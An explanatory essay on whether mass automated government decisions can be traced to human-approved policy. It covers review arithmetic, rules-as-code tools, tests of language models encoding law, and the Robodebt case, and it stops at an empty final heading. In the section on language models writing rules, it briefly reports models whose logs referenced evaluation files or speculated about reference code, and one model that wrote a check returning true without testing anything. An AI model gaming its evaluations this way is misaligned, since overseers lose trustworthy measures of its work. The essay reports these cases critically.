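# Automated Government at Scale: Can Every AI Decision Be Traced to Policy That People Approved?

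## Automated decisions at scale and the limits of human review

Automated decision-making means using a computer system to make decisions about people or organisations, such as whether to pay a benefit, renew a licence or impose a fine. Governments have done this for decades with software that applies fixed rules to the contents of a form. Some now use, or plan to use, AI systems that can read documents, choose their own steps and act on the result. These systems can decide cases much faster than officials can check them. This raises the question of whether anyone can show, when a machine issues millions of decisions in a government's name, that each one followed a policy that people had approved.

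The example throughout is an invented benefits agency that makes 10 million decisions a year on new claims, renewals, changes of circumstances and overpayments. A person needs ten minutes to review one decision properly, which means reading the facts, finding the rule and checking the reasoning that connects them.

The agency could divide the work between people and machines in several ways. An official might decide each claim and use the computer only to store the file. Or the system might propose an outcome ("refuse, income above the limit") for an official to accept or reject, which is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop". Or the system might decide the claim and write to the claimant itself, while officials set the rules, watch the error figures and can switch the system off. These supervisors see an individual claim only when somebody complains.

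In practice, approving proposals is hard to separate from the other two. An official who reopens the file and works through the claim is more or less deciding it, but one who clicks "accept" several hundred times a day is not, even if the law names her as the decision-maker. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the US government's Administrative Conference, Karanicolas (2024) called the human in the loop an unsatisfactory safeguard because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

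### From deciding cases to designing systems

The standard account of how officials stopped deciding individual cases predates modern AI. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two Dutch agencies through several decades of computerisation. They started from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has real discretion over what they get.

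The Dutch student grants office once had many officers who used their own judgement to assess applications. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters, but automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it. To print decisions from templates, it had to define categories of decision, and once it had categories, it could fix in advance which information to collect. By the early 1980s the allocating officers were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. After that,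 staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. When students began to enter their own data in the 1990s, the typing jobs started to disappear too.

In the Netherlands until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. The country then moved speeding offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central collection agency. Cameras photographed the number plates, and the agency's computers issued fixed fines with no official involved unless the driver appealed. The new law also removed some grounds for leniency. For example, a prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine because the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing.

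Bovens and Zouridis named the stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy, with full, partial and no human involvement in individual cases. Their screen-level category is broad enough to include the grants office after 1986, although its staff by then did little more than type. The fact that people handle cases therefore does not show that any of them exercises judgement.

Discretion in these agencies moved from caseworkers to the people who design the systems, who must decide what a vague legal term means in code, which data to use and which databases to link. If the benefits statute uses the word "income", a designer has to choose between last month's pay and the average of the past year. A bad choice by a caseworker would affect only her own files, but a designer's affects every claim that depends on income. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regarded building such systems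 as a form of legislation, and wanted parliaments to examine it and agencies to publish their decision trees. They also wanted hardship clauses that let citizens raise circumstances the software has no field for.

Their evidence comes from two agencies in one country, both applying "if this, then that" law to very large numbers of similar cases, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They thought the change had benefits as well as drawbacks. An automated decision does not depend on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car, and they cited research on comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. In the systems they described in 2002, a person had written every branch of the decision tree, so each choice had an author. An AI system that interprets a policy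 from its text may now settle the meaning of "income" case by case, without any designer having chosen that meaning.

### What a record can and cannot establish

Several terms that are near-synonyms in everyday speech have separate meanings here. An *approved policy* is a fixed version of a rule or instruction that a person with authority has adopted. *Traceability* means that someone can follow an action back to the approved policy, inputs and authorisation that produced it. *Auditability* is stricter, and means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. An *audit* reconstructs what a system did and checks it against policy. *Accountability* means that an identifiable person or body has to explain and justify a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences.

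A fully traceable decision can still be wrong. Suppose an agency refuses a claim on 3 March. Its log shows the exact time, the system's permission to issue refusals, an income of 2,150 taken from the tax office, and version 14 of the income rule, which the director signed on 1 February and which sets a limit of 2,000 a month. The income may belong to another person with the same name, in which case the log accurately records a mistaken decision. Or the statute may require a yearly average where version 14 uses a single month, in which case the system followed approved policy but the policy is unlawful.

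Something like the second case happened in the Netherlands. The student grants system contained a particular reading of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected, as Bovens and Zouridis noted. A perfect log of those decisions would have shown the software running as its designers intended. It would still have been useful, because when a court rejects an agency's reading of a rule, the agency has to find everyone to whom it had applied that reading.

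An experienced official may also award the right sum but record only the amount, so nobody outside the office can tell that the decision was correct. A log that the agency's staff could quietly rewrite makes decisions traceable on paper, but it is hard to audit because outsiders have no reason to trust it.

Accountability can be missing even where the records are excellent. Karanicolas warned that American policy on government AI, with its broad focus on transparency, risked neglecting accountability, which depends on transparency but also requires real opportunities for the public to affect policy. A log helps a refused claimant if she can obtain it, someone must answer her questions about it, and that person can change the result.

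### The arithmetic of review

The more decisions an automated system makes, and the more varied they are, the harder it is to review each one thoroughly. This section calls the number and variety of decisions *breadth*, and how thoroughly a reviewer examines a decision's facts, the rule applied and the reasoning *depth of review*. *Case review*, in which a person examines a single decision, is the deepest check most agencies have, and the work it requires grows in proportion to the number of cases.

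Reviewing ten million decisions at ten minutes each would take about 1.67 million hours. A full-time reviewer who works 1,650 hours a year can review 9,900 decisions, so the agency would need about 1,010 reviewers who do nothing else. A large national agency might conceivably pay for that.

Now let the volume grow tenfold while the staff stays the same. No surge in claimants is necessary. An agency that used to reassess each award once a year and now does so every month has already multiplied those decisions by twelve. With *R* reviewers working *h* hours a year on *V* decisions, the constraint is

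share of decisions reviewed × minutes per review = 60*Rh* / *V*

With 1,010 reviewers, the right-hand side falls from ten minutes at the original volume to one minute after the growth. Management must choose between reviewing fewer decisions and reviewing each one less deeply.

| Decisions a year | Hours for a full review of all | Reviewers needed | Share that 1,010 reviewers can cover at ten minutes each | Time per decision if they look at every one |
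|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.67 million | 1,010 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| 100 million | 16.7 million | 10,100 | 10% | 1 minute |
| 1 billion | 167 million | 101,000 | 1% | 6 seconds |

Even the first row assumes a generous number of reviewers. A figure of 50 is probably more realistic for an agency that automated to save money, and 50 reviewers could either properly review 5% of the original 10 million decisions or glance at each for 30 seconds.

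If one decision in a hundred is wrong, the agency makes 100,000 wrong decisions a year at the original volume and a million after the tenfold growth. If its 1,010 reviewers fully reviewed a random tenth of the cases and never missed an error, they would find about 100,000 of those and leave 900,000 in place. Better tools may shorten a review, but cutting it from ten minutes to two gives a one-time fivefold gain in capacity, which the next fivefold growth in volume uses up. These figures also assume that every reviewer knows every rule, but an agency that adds housing, disability and childcare schemes to one system will need reviewers who understand each of them.

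Bovens and Zouridis had already accepted by 2002 that accountability is "no longer feasible in each concrete case" in a large welfare state. They proposed holding people accountable for the system and ensuring that anyone treated badly could still reach a human being. Whether that is enough depends on how much of government works this way.

### What governments plan and what they run

Government use of AI has been growing. Karanicolas cited a count of 157 uses across 64 US federal agencies in 2020 and a later Government Accountability Office survey that found more than 1,200. The second figure includes planned uses, so the difference is not an exact measure of growth, and many of these tools only helped staff to find or sort things. The recent change is towards "agentic" AI, which breaks a task into steps and pursues a goal over long periods with little supervision, often using several co-ordinated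 agents. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step.

Officials from several governments formed a working group on such systems at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, they agreed that capabilities are developing faster than the governance arrangements meant to keep these systems safe and trustworthy. The group published this as its own view, not the OECD's. It is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because it comes from people who have to run the systems.

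A month later, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contractors to do it. According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), he wanted agents to have minimal privileges and would let them run without a person only inside well-analysed networks, under a good risk management framework and with continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop. Rojas was talking about IT and network security, and did not propose taking people out of decisions on food aid or farm payments. But his reason, too much work for too few people, applies equally to a benefits agency.

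The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will judge ministers and directors general partly by how fast they adopt it. The announcement does not define when a service counts as converted, so the 50% could cover anything from drafting letters to refusing claims.

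The federal government has launched something much smaller. In May it introduced four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes most of them as tools that help staff. The customer service agent, for instance, finds information for the employee who answers the public. None of the four, as described, decides a citizen's claim. In June, according to the newsletter Middle East AI News, 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints to build their own agents. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that a ministerial council reviewed the project's second phase in September. The first phase had consisted largely of training and surveying which services to convert.

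In late November the cabinet approved a full strategy and endorsed the launch of FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can obtain AI models and tools and share their own solutions. In *UAE's next AI leap*, Gokulan reported 17 technology partners and targets to train 80,000 employees, cut the time government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and run at least 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. None of the reported targets sets a standard for tracing a decision to its policy or for correcting a wrong one.

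The same week, the UAE announced a public assistant called mira, which is meant to gather documents and process requests on a resident's behalf. It too is still a plan. Saseendran's *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* gives the end of 2027 as the target for covering all government services.

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, is further along than the federation and, according to Gulf News, is also making its government rules readable by AI. Its TAMM app already has a feature, AutoGov, that handles the paperwork for renewals such as vehicle registrations and pays the fees without waiting for a request, according to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (July 2026). Few people will contest the renewal of a registration they needed anyway. But claimants do dispute refusals and demands for repayment, and if the government issued these unprompted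 too, somebody would have to review the disputed decisions.

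## Turning approved policy into rules a machine can apply

An agency that cannot review ten million decisions may still be able to review the rule behind them, provided the rule is a program that always gives the same answer to the same facts. Writing law as a program is called *rules as code*. Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes an income tax that runs on 90,000 lines of rules, which the authorities update every year to follow the law. A bad translation can harm many people at once. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat recount in *CUTECat* (2024) that more than half of Canada's civil servants had pay problems with Phoenix, an automated payroll system. Phoenix was expected to save $70 million a year, but it cost the government an unplanned $2.2 billion.

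### From clause to code

Suppose the benefits agency has to apply this short rule:

> 1. A person whose income is no more than 2,000 a month receives a heating supplement of 60 a month.
> 2. For a person with three or more children, the limit is 2,600.
> 3. A person who spends more than two weeks of a month abroad receives no supplement for that month, unless they had good cause.

A lawyer and a programmer write the approved policy as code together. They note the source clause beside each line of code and add a letter wherever the policy's text left them a choice.

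```
HEATING SUPPLEMENT, version 1, for months from January 2027

income   = claimant's pay before tax, last 12 months / 12   clause 1  A B
children = under-18s living with claimant on the 1st        clause 2  C
abroad   = whole days outside the country this month        clause 3  D

limit = 2000                                                clause 1
if children >= 3:  limit = 2600                             clause 2
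if income > limit: pay 0 and stop                           clause 1
if abroad > 14:                                             clause 3
    ask an official: "good cause?"                          clause 3  E
    if no: pay 0 and stop                                   clause 3
pay 60                                                      clause 1
```

Much of this simply copies the text. "No more than 2,000" leaves nothing to decide about a claimant who earns exactly 2,000. The lettered lines needed a decision:

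| Choice | Words in the rule | Readings the text allows | Encoders' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "income" | Before or after tax; the claimant's or the household's | Claimant's pay before tax |
| B | "a month" | The latest month, or an average over a longer period | Average of 12 months |
| C | "children" | Under 16, under 18 or still at school; living with the claimant or only supported by them | Under 18 and living with the claimant on the 1st |
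| D | "two weeks" | One unbroken stay or a total; with or without travel days | 14 whole days in total |
| E | "good cause" | The text gives no list and no formula | An official decides |

Choice B alone determines whether a claimant who earned 2,150 last month but averaged 1,900 over the year gets the supplement. The director therefore needs to see the table as well as the code before she signs, or she will approve five interpretations without knowing it.

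Before the approving official signs, someone other than the encoders works out by hand what a set of imaginary claimants should receive, and the program has to produce the same answers. After she signs, the agency releases the program with a fixed version number and the dates it covers. It also keeps the old versions, because a dispute about a past payment has to be decided under the rules that applied at the time.

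Choices like these also arise in real law. South Korea changed the size limits that decide whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise (SME), a status with tax and procurement advantages. A transitional clause let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep the status until 31 March 2018. Under the same clause, these companies "shall not be deemed SMEs" under another article, which gives a company that outgrows the limits three years of grace. This could mean that a company could not use the grace period while its transitional status lasted, or that it could never use it. Whoever writes the program has to choose one reading, because the two give different results from 1 April 2018.

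Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared both readings with the status that listed companies had stated in their annual reports. The readings diverged for 189 company-years (a company-year is one company in one year). The companies' statements fitted the stricter reading in 130 of these and the generous one in 59, though the split had looked close until an audit corrected errors in the data. These counts show how companies applied the clause, but its meaning remains open because Bae found no court or ministry that had decided the point. Bae kept the stricter reading in the program and reported results under both, which is about as much as an encoder can do with an unsettled clause.

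Even when a rule's wording is clear, a program can apply the wrong year's version. The US tax authority publishes each year's amounts the previous autumn, so a program that fetches the latest document may apply next year's figures to this year's tax. In Bae's comparison, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the 2,000 synthetic returns.

### Structural and semantic policies

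A *structural policy* is a rule that a machine can check against recorded fields. Clause 1 is structural once somebody has defined "income" and "a month". A *semantic policy* requires judgement about meaning, such as what counts as "good cause". Amounts, ages, deadlines and required signatures can usually be encoded without losing their meaning, unlike "good faith" and "reasonable effort".

Clause 3 contains both kinds. In version 1, the program counts the days, sends the case to an official to judge good cause, records her answer and applies the consequence. The agency could instead replace "good cause" with a list, such as hospital treatment or the funeral of a close relative. This would be faster, but a claimant stranded by a cancelled flight would lose the supplement. The list would be a new policy that needs its own approval, even if it is described to the director as a technical simplification.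 Or the agency could let a language model judge good cause from the claimant's letter. It would then have to find out whether the reason the model gives is the one that produced its decision, which is hard.

Decisions about German hospitals show how much can depend on a standard that is hard to encode. Health insurers there decide which hospitals may perform certain procedures. The rules set a minimum number of cases a year, but an insurer may refuse a hospital's forecast only if it has "justified substantial doubts". In the four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of sites below the minimum that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%, and a program that applied only the minimum would have rejected all of these sites.

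A field that looks structural can also depend on a judgement. The database records "living with claimant" as yes or no, but somebody has to decide which answer applies to a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent.

### Languages and engines

Statutes are awkward to program because they state a general rule first and then change it, sometimes pages later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for instance, exempts the gain on selling a home if the taxpayer owned it and lived in it for two of the last five years. The next paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a third cancels the exemption for anyone who used it in the previous two years. In an ordinary programming language, a programmer would combine these provisions into one nested test, and a lawyer could no longer match the code to the statute's paragraphs.

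Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented *Catala* (2021), a programming language whose code follows the statute's order. Each paragraph of the legal text appears in the file with its code directly beneath it. Encoders write the general rule and its exceptions separately, and the compiler determines which one applies. Encoders still have to interpret the law themselves. For example, Catala stores durations as numbers of days, so they must specify what "two years" means. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while encoding the rules in Catala.

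Catala also stops with a conflict error when two exceptions apply and the law ranks neither above the other. Goutagny and colleagues give the example of a 20% tax with a reduced rate of 10% for households that earn up to $10,000 and 15% for those with three or more children. A poor family with three children meets both exceptions. An ordinary program might apply whichever rate its programmer wrote first, but Catala's error shows the lawyers that the law has a gap.

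OpenFisca, an open-source engine that began in France, takes a more conventional approach. Programmers write each tax or benefit as a formula in Python and keep the amounts, with their dates, in separate files. When parliament raises a limit, someone updates the number without changing the formula.

Officials without programming experience may find decision tables easier to read. The Dutch government uses them in an online portal where people check whether they need a permit for building or environmental work. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, describes one that decides whether somebody who wants to put up a wind turbine must notify the authorities first. As a single table, read from the top until a row fits, the rule looks like this:

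| Generates electricity? | Rotor over 2 m? | In a wind farm of three or more? | In the North Sea? | Must notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | any | any | any | No |
| Yes | No | any | any | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | any | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Few real tables are this small. The 95 Dutch decision models that Graus studied contain 66 rules on average, spread over many linked tables.

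### How well language models write the rules

Encoding policy by hand is slow, so agencies have a reason to let a language model do it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) calls writing the rules the bottleneck of the approach, because a program that executes its rules perfectly still reproduces any flaws in them.

Some published figures mainly measure whether the code runs. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports near-perfect compilation when GPT-4o translated 13 US state laws on data breaches into Python, along with strong scores for capturing most attributes of the text. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test on French tax law in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote had valid syntax. But valid code can still get the law wrong. In one trial in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January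 2024 wrote a check that ran without errors and returned true without testing anything.

Graus compared decisions instead. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the Dutch legal text and the questions a citizen would answer, and had it write the decision tables. For the 58 decision models small enough to test this way, Graus then ran GPT-5.1's version and the official version on every possible combination of answers. On average, the two agreed on 51% to 53% of the combinations. In the best of five attempts, 19 of the 58 matched completely and 29 reached at least 90% agreement. GPT-5.1's decision model for wind turbine noise looked almost identical to the official one on a diagram but agreed with it on 30% of the combinations. The test was severe, because a combination that never occurs in practice counted as much as a common one. Graus had also switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models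 have appeared since.

Bae's results from November 2026 look much better on one measure. Given exactly the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's hand-written rule in 98.9% of 10,901 company-years. The programs matched what the companies had reported in only 89.0% of them, and the hand-written rule did so in 89.1%. Some of the mismatch with the companies' reports comes from errors in those reports, and some comes from Bae's rule leaving out a test of whether a company is independent of larger groups. An agency that checks a model's work only against its own lawyer's reading would see the 98.9% and would not detect any mistakes in that reading.

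Individual programs also varied widely around the averages. For companies under the transitional clause, individual Gemini programs agreed with Bae's rule between 73.5% and 100% of the time, even when given the exact provisions. Missing provisions were a bigger problem. For those companies in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's programs matched 93.5% of the reported statuses when Bae's retrieval system chose the provisions, but 34.8% when the model worked from a fixed list that omitted the clause.

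Models may also have access to the test answers. Bae withdrew a first round of runs because 33 of 78 logs contained names of evaluation files. In a later run, a model's working notes included speculation about the "benchmark author's reference code". An agency would therefore have to keep its test answers inaccessible to the model that writes the rules.

Based on these figures, a language model can produce a useful first draft, but people still have to find its errors. One way to find them with little effort is to compare two drafts. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares encodings of the same law by the decisions they produce. If the agency had two independent versions of the heating rule, software could search for claimants who would get different decisions under each. Every such claimant would point to an error or to a choice that nobody had written down, but the search would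 miss mistakes that both versions share.

### Testing paths instead of people

A *path* is one route through a program's tests from start to finish. The heating rule has eight. A claimant either has three or more children or does not, and in both cases there are four ways to finish: income over the limit, a short absence or none, a long absence with good cause, and a long absence without it. Every claimant follows one of these eight paths. Checking one example of each at ten minutes apiece takes 80 minutes, however many people claim, whereas reviewing ten million cases at the same rate takes 1.67 million hours. A more complex rule would take longer to check because it would have more paths.

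One example per path is too few, though. A test claimant with an income of 1,000 would not reveal that the programmer had typed 2,100 instead of 2,000, so testers add claimants just below, at and just above each limit. Even a hundred examples per path would take only about 133 hours. Path testing cannot reveal a clause that the encoders forgot, since it has no path, or an income figure that belongs to someone else. Each record should also include the version and the path, so that the agency can find everyone affected by a wrong path.

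The advantage shrinks quickly as a rule gains conditions. Twenty independent yes/no conditions allow up to 2^20, or 1,048,576, paths. At ten minutes each, reviewing one example per path would take 106 reviewers a year, and they would have to start again whenever the rule changed. Each further condition doubles the number of paths. Twenty-four conditions allow up to 16.8 million, more than the number of decisions the agency makes in a year, so reading the files would be less work.

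Few rules have a separate path for every combination of answers, because many conditions settle the case immediately. The four wind turbine questions have 16 combinations of answers but only five paths, and twenty questions in the same form would have only 21 paths. A benefits system with overlapping schemes has more paths than this but fewer than one per combination, and usually too many for people to check them all.

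Testers then have to choose which cases to run. The least demanding standard is to send at least one case down each side of every branch. Two cases are enough to do this for twenty independent conditions, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no. A stricter standard covers all four combinations of answers for every pair of conditions, which takes eight well-chosen cases. These catch errors that appear only when two conditions are combined, but they can miss errors that require three. For example, they could miss an error in the heating rule's refusal for absence, which applies only to a claimant with a low enough income, a long absence and no good cause.

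Software can also look for the paths itself. CUTECat, which Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala programs, first runs the program on an arbitrary case, such as a claimant with one child, an income of 1,500 and no days abroad, and records each condition along the way. It then reverses one condition, uses a solver to find a claimant who fits the new set (such as the same person with 15 days abroad), and runs the program again. It repeats this until it finds no new paths. It skips impossible combinations because the solver cannot find a claimant who fits them. For the French housing benefits program, which is 19,655 lines long including the legal text, CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time.

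The tool can detect a crash, a conflict between exceptions or a situation that the law does not cover, but not whether 60 was the right amount. A person must read the case to judge that, and reading all 186,390 cases at ten minutes each would take 19 reviewers a full year. So people read a selection, and cases near a limit should make up a large share of it. Agreement between Bae's hand-written rule and the companies' reports was 89% overall but 77% for companies within 20% of their revenue limit. It also makes sense to favour paths that many claimants follow and those that end in a refusal or a demand for repayment.

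For the rest, testers can state properties that must hold in every case, which a machine can check without being given the right amount. For example, a higher income, with everything else equal, should never raise the heating supplement. Bae used several such properties, including that a company far below every limit must count as small or medium. But properties also depend on their author's interpretation, and Bae based one on the stricter reading of the disputed Korean clause.

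### Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot

Abu Dhabi is now trying a version of this in daily work. On 2 November 2026, its government and OpenAI launched an initiative called Machine-Readable Government. *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Abu Dhabi Media Office's statement, and *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026) carries the state news agency's account. The initiative is part of a $3.5 billion programme for what the emirate calls an "AI-native" government (Rashid, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, 2026).

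Abu Dhabi's government has put "a defined set" of policies and regulations into machine-readable form, but the announcement does not list them. The first pilot, with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority, covers food imports and is already in production. OpenAI's models help with routine compliance checks on applications, and each assessment links to the clause behind it. Officials make the final decision. According to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026), the common format can also help officials find conflicts between departments' rules and test proposed changes before introducing them. Planned extensions include construction permits, business licences and procurement.

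The headline of Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) says times will fall from days to minutes, while CairoScene says only that this "could" happen. Neither Gulf News nor CairoScene reports the system's error rate, how many applications it has assessed, how often officials overrule it, or how anyone tested the encoded rules.

They also leave unclear whether a fixed program applies the rules or a language model reads them and makes an assessment. The authority can test a program's paths, but tests of a model cover only the cases somebody tried, and the clause the model cites may not be what produced its answer.

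CairoScene reports that the pilot's sponsors do not intend the framework to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. Refusing a benefit claim would clearly be one of those cases.

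## Approving policies in place of individual decisions

Checking the eight paths of the heating rule takes far less time than reviewing ten million files. People could therefore stay in charge of an automated agency by approving the policy and having machines apply it. Each decision would count as approved because it follows from something that a person with authority has signed. This idea, which can be called *inherited approval*, is older than computers. A minister who signs a pension regulation never meets the pensioners, but people still accept the clerks' letters as authoritative.

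The argument needs four premises:

1. The person who approved the policy understood what it would do.
2. The policy settles the case, so that whoever applies it has nothing left to choose.
3. The system applies the policy faithfully, and to true facts.
4. The person who approved the policy had the authority to adopt it.

If all four hold, a refused heating supplement is as much the director's act as if she had handled the file herself. The refusal has her authority, but she might not agree with it. By approving a limit of 2,000, she accepts that somebody with 2,001 will get nothing, but if she met that person, she might wish she had decided otherwise.

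### How the premises can fail

A signature is weak evidence that the signer understood the policy. The director can read the heating rule and its five lettered choices in an hour, but the Dutch decision models that Graus studied have 66 rules on average, and few officials could predict what a particular citizen would receive under such a model. The agency can test the director's understanding by showing her twenty invented claimants, asking what each should receive, and comparing her answers with the program's. It can also run the new version on last year's cases to see which decisions change. If a new definition of income changes 2% of ten million decisions, she is approving 200,000 changed outcomes and should look at some of them.

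Many policies leave part of the decision to judgment. Suppose that 3% of the agency's decisions, or 300,000 cases, depend on a phrase like "good cause". Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 30 full-time reviewers. If the agency has a language model judge them instead, each refusal rests on a phrase that the director approved but never defined. An aim like "reduce overpayments by 5%" is even vaguer. Many quite different systems could pursue it, so a director who approves it has not approved stopping any particular person's benefit.

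Applying a policy faithfully requires correct facts as well as a correct program. Approving the rule "refuse above 2,000" does not justify refusing a claimant who earned 1,500 but whose file contains a stranger's income, and no one can tell from the policy which files are wrong.

The director may interpret "two weeks" as 14 whole days, but she may not lower a limit that parliament has set. Authority can seem like a formality because the computer will apply her rule equally well whether or not she was allowed to make it.

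### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. Their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The system took a person's annual earnings from tax office data, divided them evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference, and anyone who could not received a demand for repayment. Some demands went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people needed payslips that were several years old.

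A student might earn nothing from July to December while on benefits, then leave benefits for a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars). Her tax record for the year to June shows $26,000. That averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system infers that she hid $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she correctly reported zero. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unlikely to be accurate for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

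The software worked as its designers intended. Anyone with access could have traced a debt back to a tax record, a formula and a budget measure that a cabinet committee had approved on 25 March 2015. But the formula was unlawful. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy declared invalid any debt decision that relied solely on averaged tax data. The government had admitted it had no proper legal basis for such debts. It had demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

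A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated how the formula came to be adopted. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reproduces the main findings. The idea came from the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the statute, which was based on actual fortnightly income. In a February 2015 briefing, the minister was told that the plan would need a change in the law, and he agreed that officials should work on one. By 3 March, the draft proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

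The ministers on the committee therefore approved a measure whose central formula the proposal had left out. Even with full knowledge, they could not have made it lawful, because only parliament could change the statute. A log entry reading "approved by cabinet, 25 March 2015" would not have shown either problem. A link to the proposal's text would have been more useful, because anyone who compared the text with a debt calculation could have seen that the two did not match.

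Later checks also failed to stop the scheme. A tribunal that heard individual appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the system kept issuing debts. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues while they prepared the cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including the minister. The scheme ended soon after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke the law.

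When Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about $112 million in 2021, he saw little evidence that anyone in charge had actually known the system was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents led to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026. The individual debts had been traceable throughout, but the public had not been able to see how officials obtained approval for the formula. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and both settlements. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

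Australia's Robodebt royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations concern the approval of policies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) wanted every new proposal to cabinet to state whether it needed a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that point. It also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the government accepted recommendations for a legal framework on automation and for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

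### Policy made by programmers

Senior officials knew about Robodebt's formula, but a policy can also change without anyone senior noticing, as the American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008). A US federal agency normally has to publish a draft of any rule that binds the public, invite comments and respond to them before adopting the rule. Programmers who then translate the rule into code may narrow a vague term, drop an exception or misread a clause, and the software applies their version to everyone. In Citron's view, these programmers have made new policy without the required procedures.

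Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, to which programmers had added more than 900 incorrect rules. One of them refused public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Nobody had proposed these rules in public, so people had no chance to object. Citron wanted agencies to publish their source code, test it thoroughly and leave decisions that need discretion to people. She also thought agencies should not automate informal policies that had never gone through public rulemaking.

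There is more reason to consult the public on the programmers' reading of a vague term than on a caseworker's daily judgments, because the programmers' reading governs every case. This is why Bovens and Zouridis regarded building such systems as a form of legislation. The number of choices makes consultation difficult in practice. The heating rule has five in three clauses, and a full public procedure for each would take longer than writing the program. An agency could publish the whole table of choices and invite comments only on those that change many awards.

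### When policies multiply

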